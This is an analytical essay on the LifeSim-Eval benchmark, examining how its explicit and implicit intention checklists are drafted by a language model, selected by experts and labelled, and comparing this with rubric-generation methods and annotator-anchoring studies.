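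### Explicit meaning needs context too

Duan and colleagues label a sub-intention as explicit if the user would express it directly, and as implicit if working it out requires reasoning about the context or the user's state. This differs from the similar-sounding distinction between explicature and implicature, because hearers need context to work out explicatures too.

The runner with the twisted ankle could ask for help in several ways:

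- "What can I take for the pain in my right ankle, which I twisted on some gravel ten minutes ago?"
- "What can I take for the pain?"
- "Anything for this?" (with a photo of the ankle)

All three messages could have roughly the same explicature, a request for something to relieve the pain in the runner's ankle. In relevance theory, the remedy is explicit in each case. But the last message is useless without the photo, so a rule that treats anything requiring context as implicit would make the remedy implicit there.

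Sperber and Wilson treat explicitness as a matter of degree. The more a hearer has to get from context, the less explicit the explicature is, so the first message is the most explicit and the photo message the least. But whether a communicated proposition develops the logical form of the utterance or is separate from it is a yes-or-no question in their theory. An annotator can't answer that question by judging how much context the hearer needs, or the other way around.

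The word "context" is also ambiguous, because it can cover both general knowledge and facts about the particular user. Most readers would take "I've had breakfast" to mean today, even if they found it on a slip of paper, because they know how often people eat breakfast. If a test ruled out general knowledge, almost nothing would be recoverable. A test that allows general knowledge but rules out facts about the particular user is more workable, and it would probably count "today" as recoverable but not the contents of the runner's photo.

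An item can be explicit even if it can't be recovered from the words alone. For scoring an assistant, it seems best to count completed and enriched requests as stated. An assistant that replies to the photo with advice on sprained wrists has misunderstood the request, not failed to anticipate an unstated need, so the mistake shouldn't lower its score for implicit needs.

### Needs that the user never communicated

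There is a bigger mismatch on the implicit side. Relevance theory divides what speakers communicate into explicatures and implicatures, but it doesn't divide everything that speakers want. An implicature is something the speaker means the hearer to pick up. Even the brief definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature*, something "meant but not said", requires the speaker to mean it. (This definition comes from Nicholas Allott, whose overview of relevance theory Duan and colleagues cite. It is too broad even so, because it would cover slips of the tongue. When Yogi Berra said that Texas had a lot of "electrical votes", he meant electoral votes but didn't implicate them.)

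A doctor who notices that a patient's eyes are yellow infers jaundice, but the patient hasn't implied it.

Several of LifeSim-Eval's implicit items are more like the yellow eyes than the refusal of toast. The man who becomes anxious after a clip about daily fast food is supposed to want "to feel more in control of his health and lifestyle choices". If he asks how bad it is to eat a hamburger every day, he may well want to feel in control, but he needn't intend the assistant to realize this, and he may not have thought of it in those terms. In another scenario, a shopper in an arts-and-crafts store on a rainy day feels overwhelmed by the choice of decorations. One of the implicit intentions is to "feel at ease adjusting to environmental factors like rain during outings". It's hard to imagine a message about decorations that would communicate this.

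Other unstated needs are communicated. In one of the benchmark's conversations, a new mother writes that she still feels a bit unsure about changing her baby's diaper and asks how she can know "for sure" when it's time. She doesn't ask for reassurance, but a reader could reasonably take her message as a request for it. If she had asked only how many diapers a newborn needs per day, she might have wanted reassurance just as much without communicating it. Whether a need is communicated therefore depends on the message and can't be determined from a list of the user's needs.

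Questions, like statements, can carry implicatures, at least in a wider use of the term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher David Braun. A man who is asked how he feels can reply "How do I look?" and mean that he feels terrible. This wider use is the relevant one for assistants, since many messages to them are questions.

So there should be three classes instead of two. Suppose the runner writes, "I've twisted my ankle and I have a race on Saturday. What can I do for the pain?" The profile mentions a stomach ulcer, but the message doesn't.

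- *Stated:* a remedy for the pain. The runner asks for this, and the hearer only has to work out which pain.
- *Communicated but unstated:* advice on whether to race. There is little reason to mention Saturday otherwise.
- *Not communicated:* a remedy that is safe with an ulcer. The runner may have forgotten about the ulcer, or may not know that ibuprofen can make it worse.

LifeSim-Eval groups the last two together. An assistant that ignores the race has missed part of the message, while one that recommends ibuprofen has failed to connect the request with the user's profile and with medical knowledge. If one assistant makes the first mistake and another makes the second, both meet one of the two implicit needs and score 50%. Like a single overall grade, the score for implicit needs doesn't show which kind of mistake an assistant made.

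The evidence also differs in strength. An annotator can defend the item about racing by pointing to the mention of Saturday, but may have only a theory about anxious people to support the one about the man's wish to feel in control.

### Why a benchmark might keep two classes anyway

A defender of LifeSim-Eval can reply that the benchmark tests how well assistants help people, not how well they interpret them. A runner with a bleeding stomach ulcer needs help whether or not the ulcer was part of the message. Duan and colleagues also define an implicit intention without mentioning communication. On this reading, relevance theory inspired the labels, but not every label has to be justified by it.

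There are also practical reasons not to add a third class. Each scenario has at most five intentions, explicit and implicit together, so many scenarios would have only one item in the third class, or none. The new boundary would also be hard to apply. Relevance theorists accept that speakers can communicate things more or less strongly, so there are borderline cases between a weak hint and no hint at all.

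What the user expects the assistant to know also matters. Someone who asks their regular doctor for a painkiller assumes the doctor will remember the ulcer, so "one that's safe for me" is arguably part of the request. The runner might expect the same of an assistant that has the profile on file, or might not know what is in it. The same words would then fall into different classes depending on what the runner expects, and an annotator who sees only the conversation couldn't tell which class applies.

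This is a good reason to report two scores, but a much weaker reason to label items with terms from relevance theory. An annotator who applied those terms strictly would have to exclude the wish to feel in control, and probably the rain. A sensible compromise is to define implicit items as needs that the user doesn't state, and to have annotators quote any words that hint at the need. In most cases, the presence of a quotation would then let researchers distinguish needs the user communicated from those the user didn't, without asking anyone to guess what the user intended.

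## Generating the checklist with a language model

The first draft of every LifeSim-Eval checklist comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each scenario, Duan and colleagues give it four things:

- the user's profile, including personality and preferences
- the scene, which describes the surroundings
- the event, such as the twisted ankle
- the user's overall intent, in a sentence or two

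This list doesn't include the user's messages because the simulated user writes them later, from instructions that contain the finished checklist items.

The checklist depends heavily on the overall intent, which is a wish from the chatbot logs that DeepSeek-V3.2 has adapted to the simulated user's life. In one of the simulator's events, a man slips on a wet path at the zoo and twists his ankle. His intent is to get a recovery plan that minimizes walking, exercises to do at home, and advice on whether his employer would let him work remotely, while he continues a muscle-building program.

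DeepSeek-V3.2 then has to split the intent into two to six sub-intentions. Each must be a single sentence of fewer than 25 words, and no two may mean the same thing. Duan and colleagues tell the model to cover different kinds of needs, such as practical needs, emotional needs, cognitive goals and relational concerns. The model can reason before it returns a plain list with no labels.

For the man at the zoo, the practical items would mostly repeat parts of his intent. The intent doesn't mention feelings, so the model has to infer emotional items from his profile and the event. Because the instructions call for variety, the draft may well include an emotional need whether or not this user has one. The overwhelmed shopper who hopes to feel at ease about rain could be an example, since the event description mentions rain outside the store and the model seems to have turned that into a need.

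Human experts then choose items from the draft and, as Duan and colleagues describe this step, add none of their own. If DeepSeek-V3.2 leaves a need out of the draft, the benchmark doesn't include it, and no assistant loses points for missing it.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is also one of the assistants tested. It scored 50.8% for completing implicit intents, and its "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, scored 58.2%. The best model from another company, GPT-5, scored 48.9%, although it came first on explicit intents. DeepSeek's models may be good at this, but they may also have an advantage at guessing needs that DeepSeek-V3.2 generated. Duan and colleagues could check this by having a different model draft the lists.

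### Splitting the instruction or asking freely

A simpler way to get a checklist is to split the user's instruction into its stated constraints and turn each one into a yes/no question. Qin and colleagues did this by hand for the 500 instructions in InFoBench (2024). One instruction is to write a two-page non-disclosure agreement with at most 250 words per page, a confidentiality period of five years and a line of dashes between the pages.

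Wadhwa and colleagues automated this method for comparison with their own system, EvalAgent. They gave a model the instruction alone and asked it to list only the constraints that the instruction explicitly mentions. The model returned about six criteria per task. Human raters called 96% of them obvious, which is expected because a model that follows the prompt won't list implicit criteria.

A freely prompted model can go beyond the instruction. In Wadhwa and colleagues' version, the model takes criteria from the instruction or adds "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain", and returns about nine per task. For WildBench, also from 2024, Lin and colleagues combined lists from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus so that the checklist would not reflect the biases of a single model.

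GER-Eval, a study described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), found that rubrics from the same model are consistent with each other but rubrics from different models vary a lot. If this also holds for everyday needs, LifeSim-Eval's checklists would have been noticeably different if another model had drafted them.

*KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice the underlying problem in a professional task without a hint. At least three drafters, drawn from Gemini, Claude and GPT models, each write their own criteria, and the benchmark's author picks the strongest. At most one criterion may be something any model would catch. The drafters see the documented solution and a list of common errors, so they don't have to discover the unstated problem themselves.

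Another method is to merge answers instead of checklists. In *OmniBench* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), several models with search access answer a real user's question. Claude 3.7 combines their answers into a single standard answer, keeping what they agree on and adding details that only some of them mention. The key points of the standard answer then become checklist items. This should catch points that one model forgets, but a need that every model overlooks can't become an item. Those needs should matter most in a test of implicit intentions.

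### Searching for expert advice

EvalAgent gets its criteria from the web instead of relying on what a model thinks of unprompted. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, carries out every step except the search itself. For the user who wants help with an academic talk on coffee intake and research productivity, the algorithm works like this:

1. **Write queries.** The model writes three search queries about how to do the task, such as "what are the key components of an academic talk". Searching for the user's own words could return pages on what to say about coffee, not on how to structure a talk.
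2. **Search.** Google returns 30 pages for each query.
3. **Filter.** The model rates each page from 1 to 5 for expertise and from 0 to 2 for relevance, and keeps the best five per query.
4. **Extract advice.** The model answers the query from each page separately, or returns "no answer" if the page has no useful advice.
5. **Summarize.** The model merges the answers to each query into one list. It must not delete any points or add its own inferences.
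6. **Write criteria.** The model merges the three lists and rewrites the advice to fit the instruction, in the form "the response should...". It then drops criteria that can't apply to a single written response, such as advice to revise after feedback.
7. **Rank.** The model scores each criterion from 0 to 10 for relevance and sorts the list.

This produces about 22 criteria per task. Web advice is unlikely to cover demands specific to the instruction, so the full system adds 30 criteria from free prompting and ranks all the criteria together.

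Human raters called 58% of the criteria from the web search obvious, compared with 78% of the criteria from a model allowed to list 30. They also rated the web criteria slightly less useful, at 2.46 against 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 3.

Assistants also miss unstated criteria more often than stated ones. GPT-4o's first responses met 57% of the web criteria but 79% of the constraints from instruction splitting. When Wadhwa and colleagues pointed out each unmet criterion and asked for a revision, both figures rose to 90%, so GPT-4o could usually meet an unstated criterion once someone stated it.

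The method suits writing tasks because the web has plenty of writing advice. For the runner with the twisted ankle, it would probably find pages that explain when a sprain needs a doctor. It would not account for the runner's stomach ulcer, because EvalAgent receives only the instruction. EvalAgent's results therefore don't show that a model can generate checklist items that depend on the user's profile or surroundings, as most of LifeSim-Eval's implicit items do.

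### Tying each criterion to a document

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents that write long research reports and ties every criterion to a passage on Wikipedia. It starts from 48 Wikipedia articles and follows links up to three steps away, which gives a tree of about 1,500 topics per article. Claude Opus 4.8 selects ten branches of a tree and writes a research question about their general theme, without listing the topics in them.

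The model then writes one criterion for each link to test whether the report covers the relationship between the two topics. The model may use only the Wikipedia text that Huang and colleagues supply, so anyone can trace a criterion to its source. The benchmark has 44,102 criteria for 144 questions, or about 306 per question.

Most of these criteria are implicit in a broad sense, because the question doesn't name the topics. But a Wikipedia passage only shows that a relationship exists, not that the person asking wants to read about it. An article on sprained ankles may well link to the names of the ligaments, but a runner in pain doesn't need them. The best of the 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 57% for coverage, and it is hard to say how much of what it left out a reader would miss.

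### How much of a human list a model recovers

To compare generation methods, Wadhwa and colleagues used criteria from existing human lists and measured recall:

recall = human criteria that the generated list covers / all human criteria

These are the averages over three sets of writing tasks, on which the generated lists were somewhat longer than usual:

| Method | Criteria per task | Recall |
|---|---|---|
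| Splitting the instruction | 7 | 0.28 |
| Free prompting | 15 | 0.39 |
| EvalAgent, web criteria only | 25 | 0.50 |
| Free prompting for 30 criteria | 30 | 0.62 |
| Free prompting for 60 criteria | 60 | 0.69 |
| EvalAgent, full system | 55 | 0.74 |

Splitting the instruction recovers little more than a quarter of what people care about, so people expect more than they state. Most of the remaining improvement comes from asking for more criteria. A model that writes 60 criteria reaches 0.69 without search, and the web criteria alone do worse than 30 criteria from free prompting. The full system beats the list of 60 by 0.05 on average and by 0.08 on short stories, where it scores 0.62.

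Recall doesn't penalize irrelevant items, so it favors long lists. LifeSim-Eval's limit of six items makes the drafts easy to check but leaves little room for needs that the model wouldn't think of first.

The matching was also lenient. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the criteria and judged whether they covered the human ones. One person wanted a response to feel "personal and heartfelt, rather than a list format". The model matched this with criteria about including a personal touch and lessons learned, neither of which rules out a list.

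A recall of 1 wouldn't mean that a generated list was complete, because the human lists are incomplete too. The reasons differ between the three sets:

- *Short stories.* All 12 tasks use the same 14 criteria, taken from a general test of creative writing. None of them is about what a particular story needs.
- *Students' own prompts.* Graduate students wrote prompts, read the responses and commented on at least three aspects of each. Wadhwa and colleagues turned the comments into criteria. The students knew what they wanted, but people who review an answer tend to mention what stands out, not everything they needed from it.
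- *Various kinds of writing.* A language model wrote these criteria and people only verified them. Recall is highest here, at 0.86 for the full system, which may partly be because one model is being compared with another.

Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat the human lists as a rough guide to what people find important, not as a gold standard. A generated item without a human counterpart might be irrelevant, or people might have forgotten to write it down. Unstated needs are probably the easiest to forget, because people often take them for granted.

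### Which generated items help a judge model

Furuhashi and colleagues took a different approach in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, from August 2025. They tested whether generated items bring a judge model's verdicts closer to those of people. GPT-4o wrote the checklists under six policies:

- a basic prompt for precise yes/no questions
- the same prompt, plus an instruction to consider what the answer might be
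- half as many items as the basic checklist
- one and a half times as many items
- a revision of the basic checklist after GPT-4o criticizes it
- an existing prompt from 2024, which asks for two to eight items

This gave almost 23,000 items. Eight judge models, GPT-4o and seven smaller open models, used them to choose the better of two responses or to rate a response from 1 to 5. No policy was best for every judge. When choosing between two responses, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. When rating single responses, half of the judges did worst with the basic checklist.

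Furuhashi and colleagues also compared 158 generated items with 116 items that people had written for the same InFoBench tasks. Of the generated items, 104 (66%) had a human equivalent. People wrote the InFoBench lists by splitting instructions into their stated constraints, so this overlap mainly shows that GPT-4o can restate an instruction. Many of the other 54 generated items covered something that the instruction didn't state but that mattered for judging the response.

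To find out which items help, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time. They counted an item as helpful if removing it moved the judge's scores away from the human scores. They sorted 89 helpful items by hand and found that 51 (57%) restated something in the question and 25 (28%) captured something important that the question left unstated. The rest covered things like tone, clarity and optional extras.

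This shows that a model can generate unstated criteria that are useful for grading, but not whether they are more or less likely to help than stated ones, because Furuhashi and colleagues don't report what share of all the generated items was unstated. If that share was also 28%, the two kinds were about equally likely to help, but if it was 50%, unstated items helped less often.

It is also weak evidence that users have the needs in question. The tasks come without a user profile, so the unstated items are general expectations, and only one small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, was used to determine which items were helpful. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that more than 85% of the items that made this judge worse were reasonable. Since a reasonable item can hurt the judge's scores, an item that improves them doesn't necessarily describe a real need.

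### Generated and human-written rubrics in 2026

More recent comparisons are less favorable to generated lists. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses and had people write a rubric for each instruction without seeing the responses. The rubrics include unstated requirements, such as avoiding jargon when a user wants to explain blockchain to their grandparents.

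Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human-written items. Between 24% and 46% of the generated items matched a human-written one, well below the 66% in Furuhashi and colleagues' comparison. The most likely explanation is that RubricBench's annotators wrote down unstated requirements while InFoBench's kept to the instructions, although the two research teams also matched items differently.

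The missing items made a large difference to judge models. The table shows how often three of them picked the response that people preferred:

| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, which drafts LifeSim-Eval's checklists, gained 19 points from its own rubric and another 27 from the human one. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap between the two. Another judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 58.0% with its own rubrics but 75.4% with two randomly chosen items from each human rubric.

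One of the test questions is "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Nobody can answer this without an interest rate, so the human rubric requires the assistant to ask for one. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an assistant that assumes 3% and penalizes one that asks.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs of responses. Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, including many where the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident, and a rubric that rewards polish will do especially badly on these. They also count generated items with no human match as "hallucinations", which seems too harsh because the annotators were supposed to list only essential requirements, and a reviewer then removed everything the annotators hadn't agreed on. Newer models have overtaken the ones in the table and may write better rubrics.

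*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) replaced human rubrics with generated ones for grading students' short answers, and the grading often got worse. In one data set, the human rubric covers the number and variety of scientific questions a student asks, while the generated one emphasizes depth of understanding. Both are sensible, but a model can't infer from the task alone which one the teacher cares about.

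*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compares rubrics from a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, with rubrics that physicians wrote for health questions. In one question, a woman in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric covers getting the staff to arrange transport and what to do if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby. The model's rubric mentions warning signs and a quick transfer to a better-equipped facility, but leaves out most details specific to her situation.

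Some of the model's items also had the wrong sign. In these rubrics, a response gains or loses points for each description that fits it. The model assigned −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a careful response loses points. Mistakes like this may help explain why the same physician-written answers averaged −0.035 with the model's rubrics and 0.366 with the physicians'.

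Dhole and Agichtein got better results when they showed the model human rubrics for similar questions. The average rose to 0.408, and the correlation with scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. The new rubrics missed fewer of the physicians' items but contained more repetition, which can make a single need count twice.

The model that drafts LifeSim-Eval's checklist receives the user's profile and overall intent, so it doesn't have to infer them from a single message. This probably helps it identify needs such as a painkiller that is safe for someone with an ulcer. But Duan and colleagues tested only whether the generated intentions were reasonable, not whether people in the same situations would have listed the same ones.

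## Human selection and verification of the generated items

After DeepSeek-V3.2 drafts a LifeSim-Eval checklist, experts select the items to keep, and annotators later verify the labels a language model has given those items.

Selecting items requires predicting what somebody else wants without an answer key, while verifying them requires applying a definition to items already on the list. A bad selection changes which needs count at all, whereas a wrong label moves an item from one score to the other.

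Suppose the draft for the runner with the twisted ankle had five items: relief, technique, prevention, when to see a doctor and how soon to jog again (the last two are invented for this example). One expert keeps relief, technique and prevention. Another thinks a runner in pain isn't worried about future jogs, so drops only prevention. An assistant replies with a remedy, advice on technique and a list of symptoms that require a doctor. Both experts' lists look sensible, but the reply scores 0% on implicit needs with the first (0 of 1) and 50% with the second (1 of 2).

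Duan and colleagues don't report how many drafted items the experts removed, how often different experts would have kept the same items, or how many labels the annotators changed, so it is hard to know how much the human steps affected the final items and labels.

### What the check on 50 scenarios measures

Duan and colleagues tested the quality of the intentions separately. They asked two experts whether the intentions in 50 randomly chosen scenarios were reasonable. On average, the experts judged 98.1% of the explicit intentions and 96.2% of the implicit ones reasonable. Duan and colleagues conclude that the intentions are highly consistent with those of real users.

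This conclusion goes further than the test does. An intention is reasonable if somebody in that situation could plausibly have it, and a checklist can go wrong in several other ways:

| Mistake in the runner's checklist | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| It includes a training plan for a marathon tomorrow | yes |
| It includes "feel confident in the park again", which some runners want but this one doesn't | probably not |
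| It leaves out when to see a doctor | no |
| It labels prevention as explicit | no |

The experts judged only the items they were shown, so a list with one good item would score 100% even if it missed five others. An item's label doesn't affect the score either, because wanting to avoid another sprain is equally reasonable whether or not the runner asks about it.

The percentages have no baseline. If the experts had also seen items written for a different user with a similar injury, they might have called 90% of those reasonable too. In that case, 96.2% would mostly show that people readily accept plausible-sounding wishes. Mixing in such decoys would be an easy improvement.

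It is also unclear how much the experts' selection contributed to the high percentage. Duan and colleagues describe the intentions in this check as automatically generated, but they already had labels, which come after selection in the procedure. Experts may therefore have already removed the strange ones, which would raise the percentage.

The check rules out one serious problem, that the checklists are full of nonsense. The gap between the two classes is too small to mean much, since with about 100 items in each class it would be two items.

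### Who decides what the user cares about

LifeSim-Eval's experts have to guess the priorities of a fictional user, so no real user can correct them. Other benchmarks leave this judgment to a panel, the people who write the criteria, or the person who made the request.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, the benchmark for agents on a simulated device, one person revises each scenario that a model drafted, and two other experts review it independently. The reviewers apply the tests for discoverability and shared expectations, and check that each requirement has a clear pass condition, such as whether the agent looked for a backup before deleting any file. The scenario stays only if the decision is unanimous.

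Requiring every expert to agree makes a panel strict. Suppose each of the two experts independently accepts 20% of bad requirements and rejects 10% of good ones. If both must agree, only 4% of the bad requirements get through (0.2 × 0.2), but 19% of the good ones are lost (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). This is a good trade for a benchmark about deleting files, where an agent shouldn't fail because of one person's quirk. It would be worse for LifeSim-Eval, which is largely meant to test personal needs that not everybody recognizes. The experts' mistakes may not be independent, though, because both read the same draft.

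*Implicit Intelligence* keeps a scenario only if it passes the panel and at least one leading model scores 70% or less on it while another scores 100%. The best of the 16 models tested passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. The benchmark leaves out scenarios that every model got right, so this result doesn't mean that agents miss unstated requirements half the time in ordinary use.

Sharma and colleagues used no model drafts in ResearchRubrics, partly because people who only verify a model's rubric may anchor on it, meaning that the suggested answer sways their judgment. One expert wrote each prompt and its criteria, a second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third independently reviewed the result and made final changes. The experts had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and were good at designing tasks. They worked on topics they knew but were not necessarily specialists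 in them.

This took more than 2,800 hours, or about an hour per criterion. At that rate, LifeSim-Eval's 1,200 scenarios would take around 6,000 hours if each had five intentions. Writing everything by hand also doesn't completely remove anchoring, because the second and third experts still start from a draft and may defer to a colleague as easily as to a model.

Wadhwa and colleagues collected their Ask-then-Critique data through a course assignment for graduate students. Each student wrote two prompts, got answers to both from two of three assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI), and assessed the answers without help from AI. This produced 312 prompts and 624 evaluations.

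Splitting these prompts into their stated constraints recovered only 29% of the students' criteria, so even people who were about to grade the answer themselves did not state most of what they cared about.

The assignment probably influenced what the students cared about. It required them to find a flaw in at least two of the four answers and suggested adding more constraints to make this easier. It also included a sample prompt for a travel blog post about Austin, with correctness, engagement and structure as criteria, and students may well have reused those criteria.

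Requesters are the best judges of their own preferences, but not of needs they don't know about. A runner with a stomach ulcer who doesn't know that ibuprofen can make it worse won't put a safe painkiller on the list, while a pharmacist would. It seems best to ask requesters which needs matter to them, ask experts which needs the requesters have overlooked, and record who contributed each item. LifeSim-Eval could approximate this by recruiting people who have recently sprained an ankle, since its runner can't answer questions.

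### How suggestions change people's answers

Sharma and colleagues raise anchoring as a possible problem but don't measure it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measures it in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations.

The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic. Five people labeled each excerpt, choosing from 20 possible labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Some worked without help. Others saw labels from GPT-4 as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. They could ignore these suggestions.

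Most people followed them:

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five annotators had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy (F1) with the majority's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it found, and a perfect score is 1. The 0.79 is for the plain list of tags. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and only the answer key changed, because the people who produced it had seen GPT-4's answers. Showing people Llama 3.1's suggestions raised Llama's F1 from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

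The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. With the suggestions, annotators found 19 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, compared with only four without them.

What looks like anchoring can be a legitimate correction, though, because a person may overlook a label and rightly realize that it fits when they see it suggested. Schroeder and colleagues also found no significant change in how often annotators failed simple comprehension questions, so people were still reading. But oversights probably don't explain a doubling of the overlap, and where the right label is a matter of interpretation, it is hard to show that the assisted version is better. The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66–79 seconds with them, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how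 helpful the suggestions were.

Annotators' tendency to accept suggested labels is a concern for LifeSim-Eval. Whether prevention counts as explicit is debatable, so an annotator who sees it labeled "implicit" will probably accept that, and might have accepted "explicit" as readily. If several annotators see the same label, they will also agree more often, which raises kappa or alpha without improving the labels. Duan and colleagues may have used more careful annotators than crowdworkers, but Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts resist suggestions better.

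*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a task with right and wrong answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI", and asked whether the value was correct. They had written these values themselves so that they could plant particular errors. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

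People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

So human review does work for mistakes that people can see. An item about tomorrow's marathon is this kind of mistake, and selection probably removes most of them. A wrong explicit or implicit label is more like the errors that people missed, since the item itself looks fine and only the definition shows that the label is wrong. Suppose the model mislabels 20% of the items. If annotators catch 82% of those, 3.6% of all items stay wrong, but if they catch 31%, 13.8% do. (This ignores correct labels that annotators change by mistake.)

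The low figure doesn't prove that the suggestions misled anyone, because Beck and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without them. The figure may be low because the task was hard. For one table, the suggested value was correct, but people needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% accepted it. If people had blindly trusted the AI, nearly all of them would have accepted it.

Several other results are useful for anyone who designs a review:

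- People who had to type in the correct value when they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer of them. The effect on accuracy was small.
- People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, according to a survey that 1,230 of the participants had taken a week or more earlier.
- A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.
- Three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make people noticeably more careful later.

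Annotators who have to type a justification only when they change a label have a reason to leave it alone. This is easy to fix by requiring the same amount of work whichever label they choose. Duan and colleagues could also measure the problem directly by reversing a random tenth of the labels before the annotators see them and counting how many the annotators correct.

### Letting people judge first

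Some newer projects try to benefit from a model's suggestions while limiting their influence on reviewers. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for testing AI applications, reviewers see a judge model's label and the passages it highlighted. To make reviewers less likely to defer to the model, the system requires them to choose a label from the full set of options instead of clicking "approve" or "reject".

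This is probably too weak on its own. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also had to choose their own labels when the suggestions appeared as a list of tags, and they still followed most of the suggestions.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026) labels what a text reveals about its writer or speaker. Annotators make their own first judgment before they see the model's output, and an expert later reviews the cases where they and the model disagree. With this order, researchers can count how often annotators change their minds, and the model can still catch oversights. For example, when an Italian speaker remarked that something didn't look vegetarian, the model correctly applied the label "vegetarian", which the annotators had initially missed.

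The expert reviews only disagreements, so never sees a mistake that the annotators and the model both make. This could happen often with explicit and implicit labels, where both might treat any mention of a feeling as implicit. The expert could estimate how common these shared mistakes are by also reviewing a random sample of the cases where everyone agrees.

People can also write the checklist first and have a model criticize it, as Park and colleagues did for TRUEBench, the benchmark of office tasks. Annotators wrote the constraints for each task, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 then checked them for errors or contradictions, unnecessary constraints and missing ones. People revised the list until they had dealt with all the defects.

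Park and colleagues later tested how well another model, OpenAI's o3, could identify the lists that people had changed. It reached an F1 of 0.61 when instructed to look for missing constraints, unnecessary constraints and errors together. When instructed to look for only one of these problems, it reached 0.50 for missing constraints, 0.36 for unnecessary ones and 0.18 for errors. The human drafts were apparently mostly correct but incomplete, and the check on LifeSim-Eval's 50 scenarios can't measure completeness. These scores may slightly overstate how well the method works, because people made their changes after reading a similar model's feedback.

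There is some evidence that the finished lists capture what people want. Three people judged 150 responses to TRUEBench tasks without any criteria, and Park and colleagues compared the majority verdict with a judge model's. Agreement (kappa) was 0.47 when the judge used the checklists and 0.40 when it gave a single score without specific criteria. The improvement is modest and depends on the judge as well as the checklist, but the people hadn't seen the items and so couldn't anchor on them.

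Reviewers may check model drafts more reliably when they can look things up. The retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, covers systems that search for documents and then write an answer. A model drafts short facts that a good answer should contain, and human assessors edit them and mark each one as "vital" or "okay". This resembles selection in LifeSim-Eval, except that less important facts stay on the list with a lower status instead of being removed. Assessors can compare a fact with a document, whereas LifeSim-Eval's experts have no comparable way to check whether a shopper hopes to feel at ease about the rain.

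### Criteria that people discover by reading replies

Even careful people can't always say in advance what they want. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues described *criteria drift*, in which people revise their grading criteria after seeing a model's outputs, because they need to read outputs to find out what their criteria are.

This probably affects unstated needs more than stated ones. The runner, having asked about the pain, knows in advance that the reply should help with it. But the runner may not realize that the reply's length matters until they are sitting on a park bench with eleven paragraphs on ligaments to read.

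After writing their first constraints, TRUEBench's annotators also studied how various models responded and found requirements that weren't obvious from the prompts. Park and colleagues call these expectations "difficult to predefine". The Ask-then-Critique students read the answers before writing their criteria, so their lists can include needs they might not have thought of beforehand.

LifeSim-Eval fixes its items before any conversation takes place, so nobody can adjust them to favor or punish a particular assistant. If people revise the items after reading replies, the result depends on which assistants' replies they read.

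Suppose the runner has six needs, and two assistants each meet five of them. Assistant A doesn't say when to see a doctor, and assistant B doesn't say how soon to jog again. The original checklist has only the four needs that both assistants meet, so both score 100%. A reviewer then reads A's reply, notices that it lacks advice on when to see a doctor, and adds an item for that. Now A scores 80% (4 of 5) and B still scores 100%, although they are equally good. If the reviewer also reads B's reply and adds an item for when to jog again, both score 83% (5 of 6).

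A sensible compromise is to revise the items in a trial run with replies from several different assistants, then freeze them before comparing other assistants. The trial run would catch needs that people notice only when a reply ignores them. The trial assistants shouldn't appear in the final ranking, because the new items will tend to cover whatever those assistants got wrong.

If researchers revise the items in LifeSim-Eval later, they have to run every conversation again, because the revision also changes the simulated user's instructions and therefore what the user says. In a benchmark with fixed prompts, they can keep the old replies and have the judge models score them again.

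## Labelling intentions by whether they can be recovered from the utterance

Duan and colleagues label sub-intentions in LifeSim-Eval by "semantic recoverability". A sub-intention is explicit if the user would express it directly, and implicit if it must be inferred from the context or the user's state.

At this stage the simulated user hasn't written anything, so nobody can run the test that the name suggests, which is to read the user's message and try to work out what the user wants.

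### The labeling prompt

The model that assigns the labels receives four things:

- the user's profile
- the scene, such as the time and place
- the event, such as the twisted ankle
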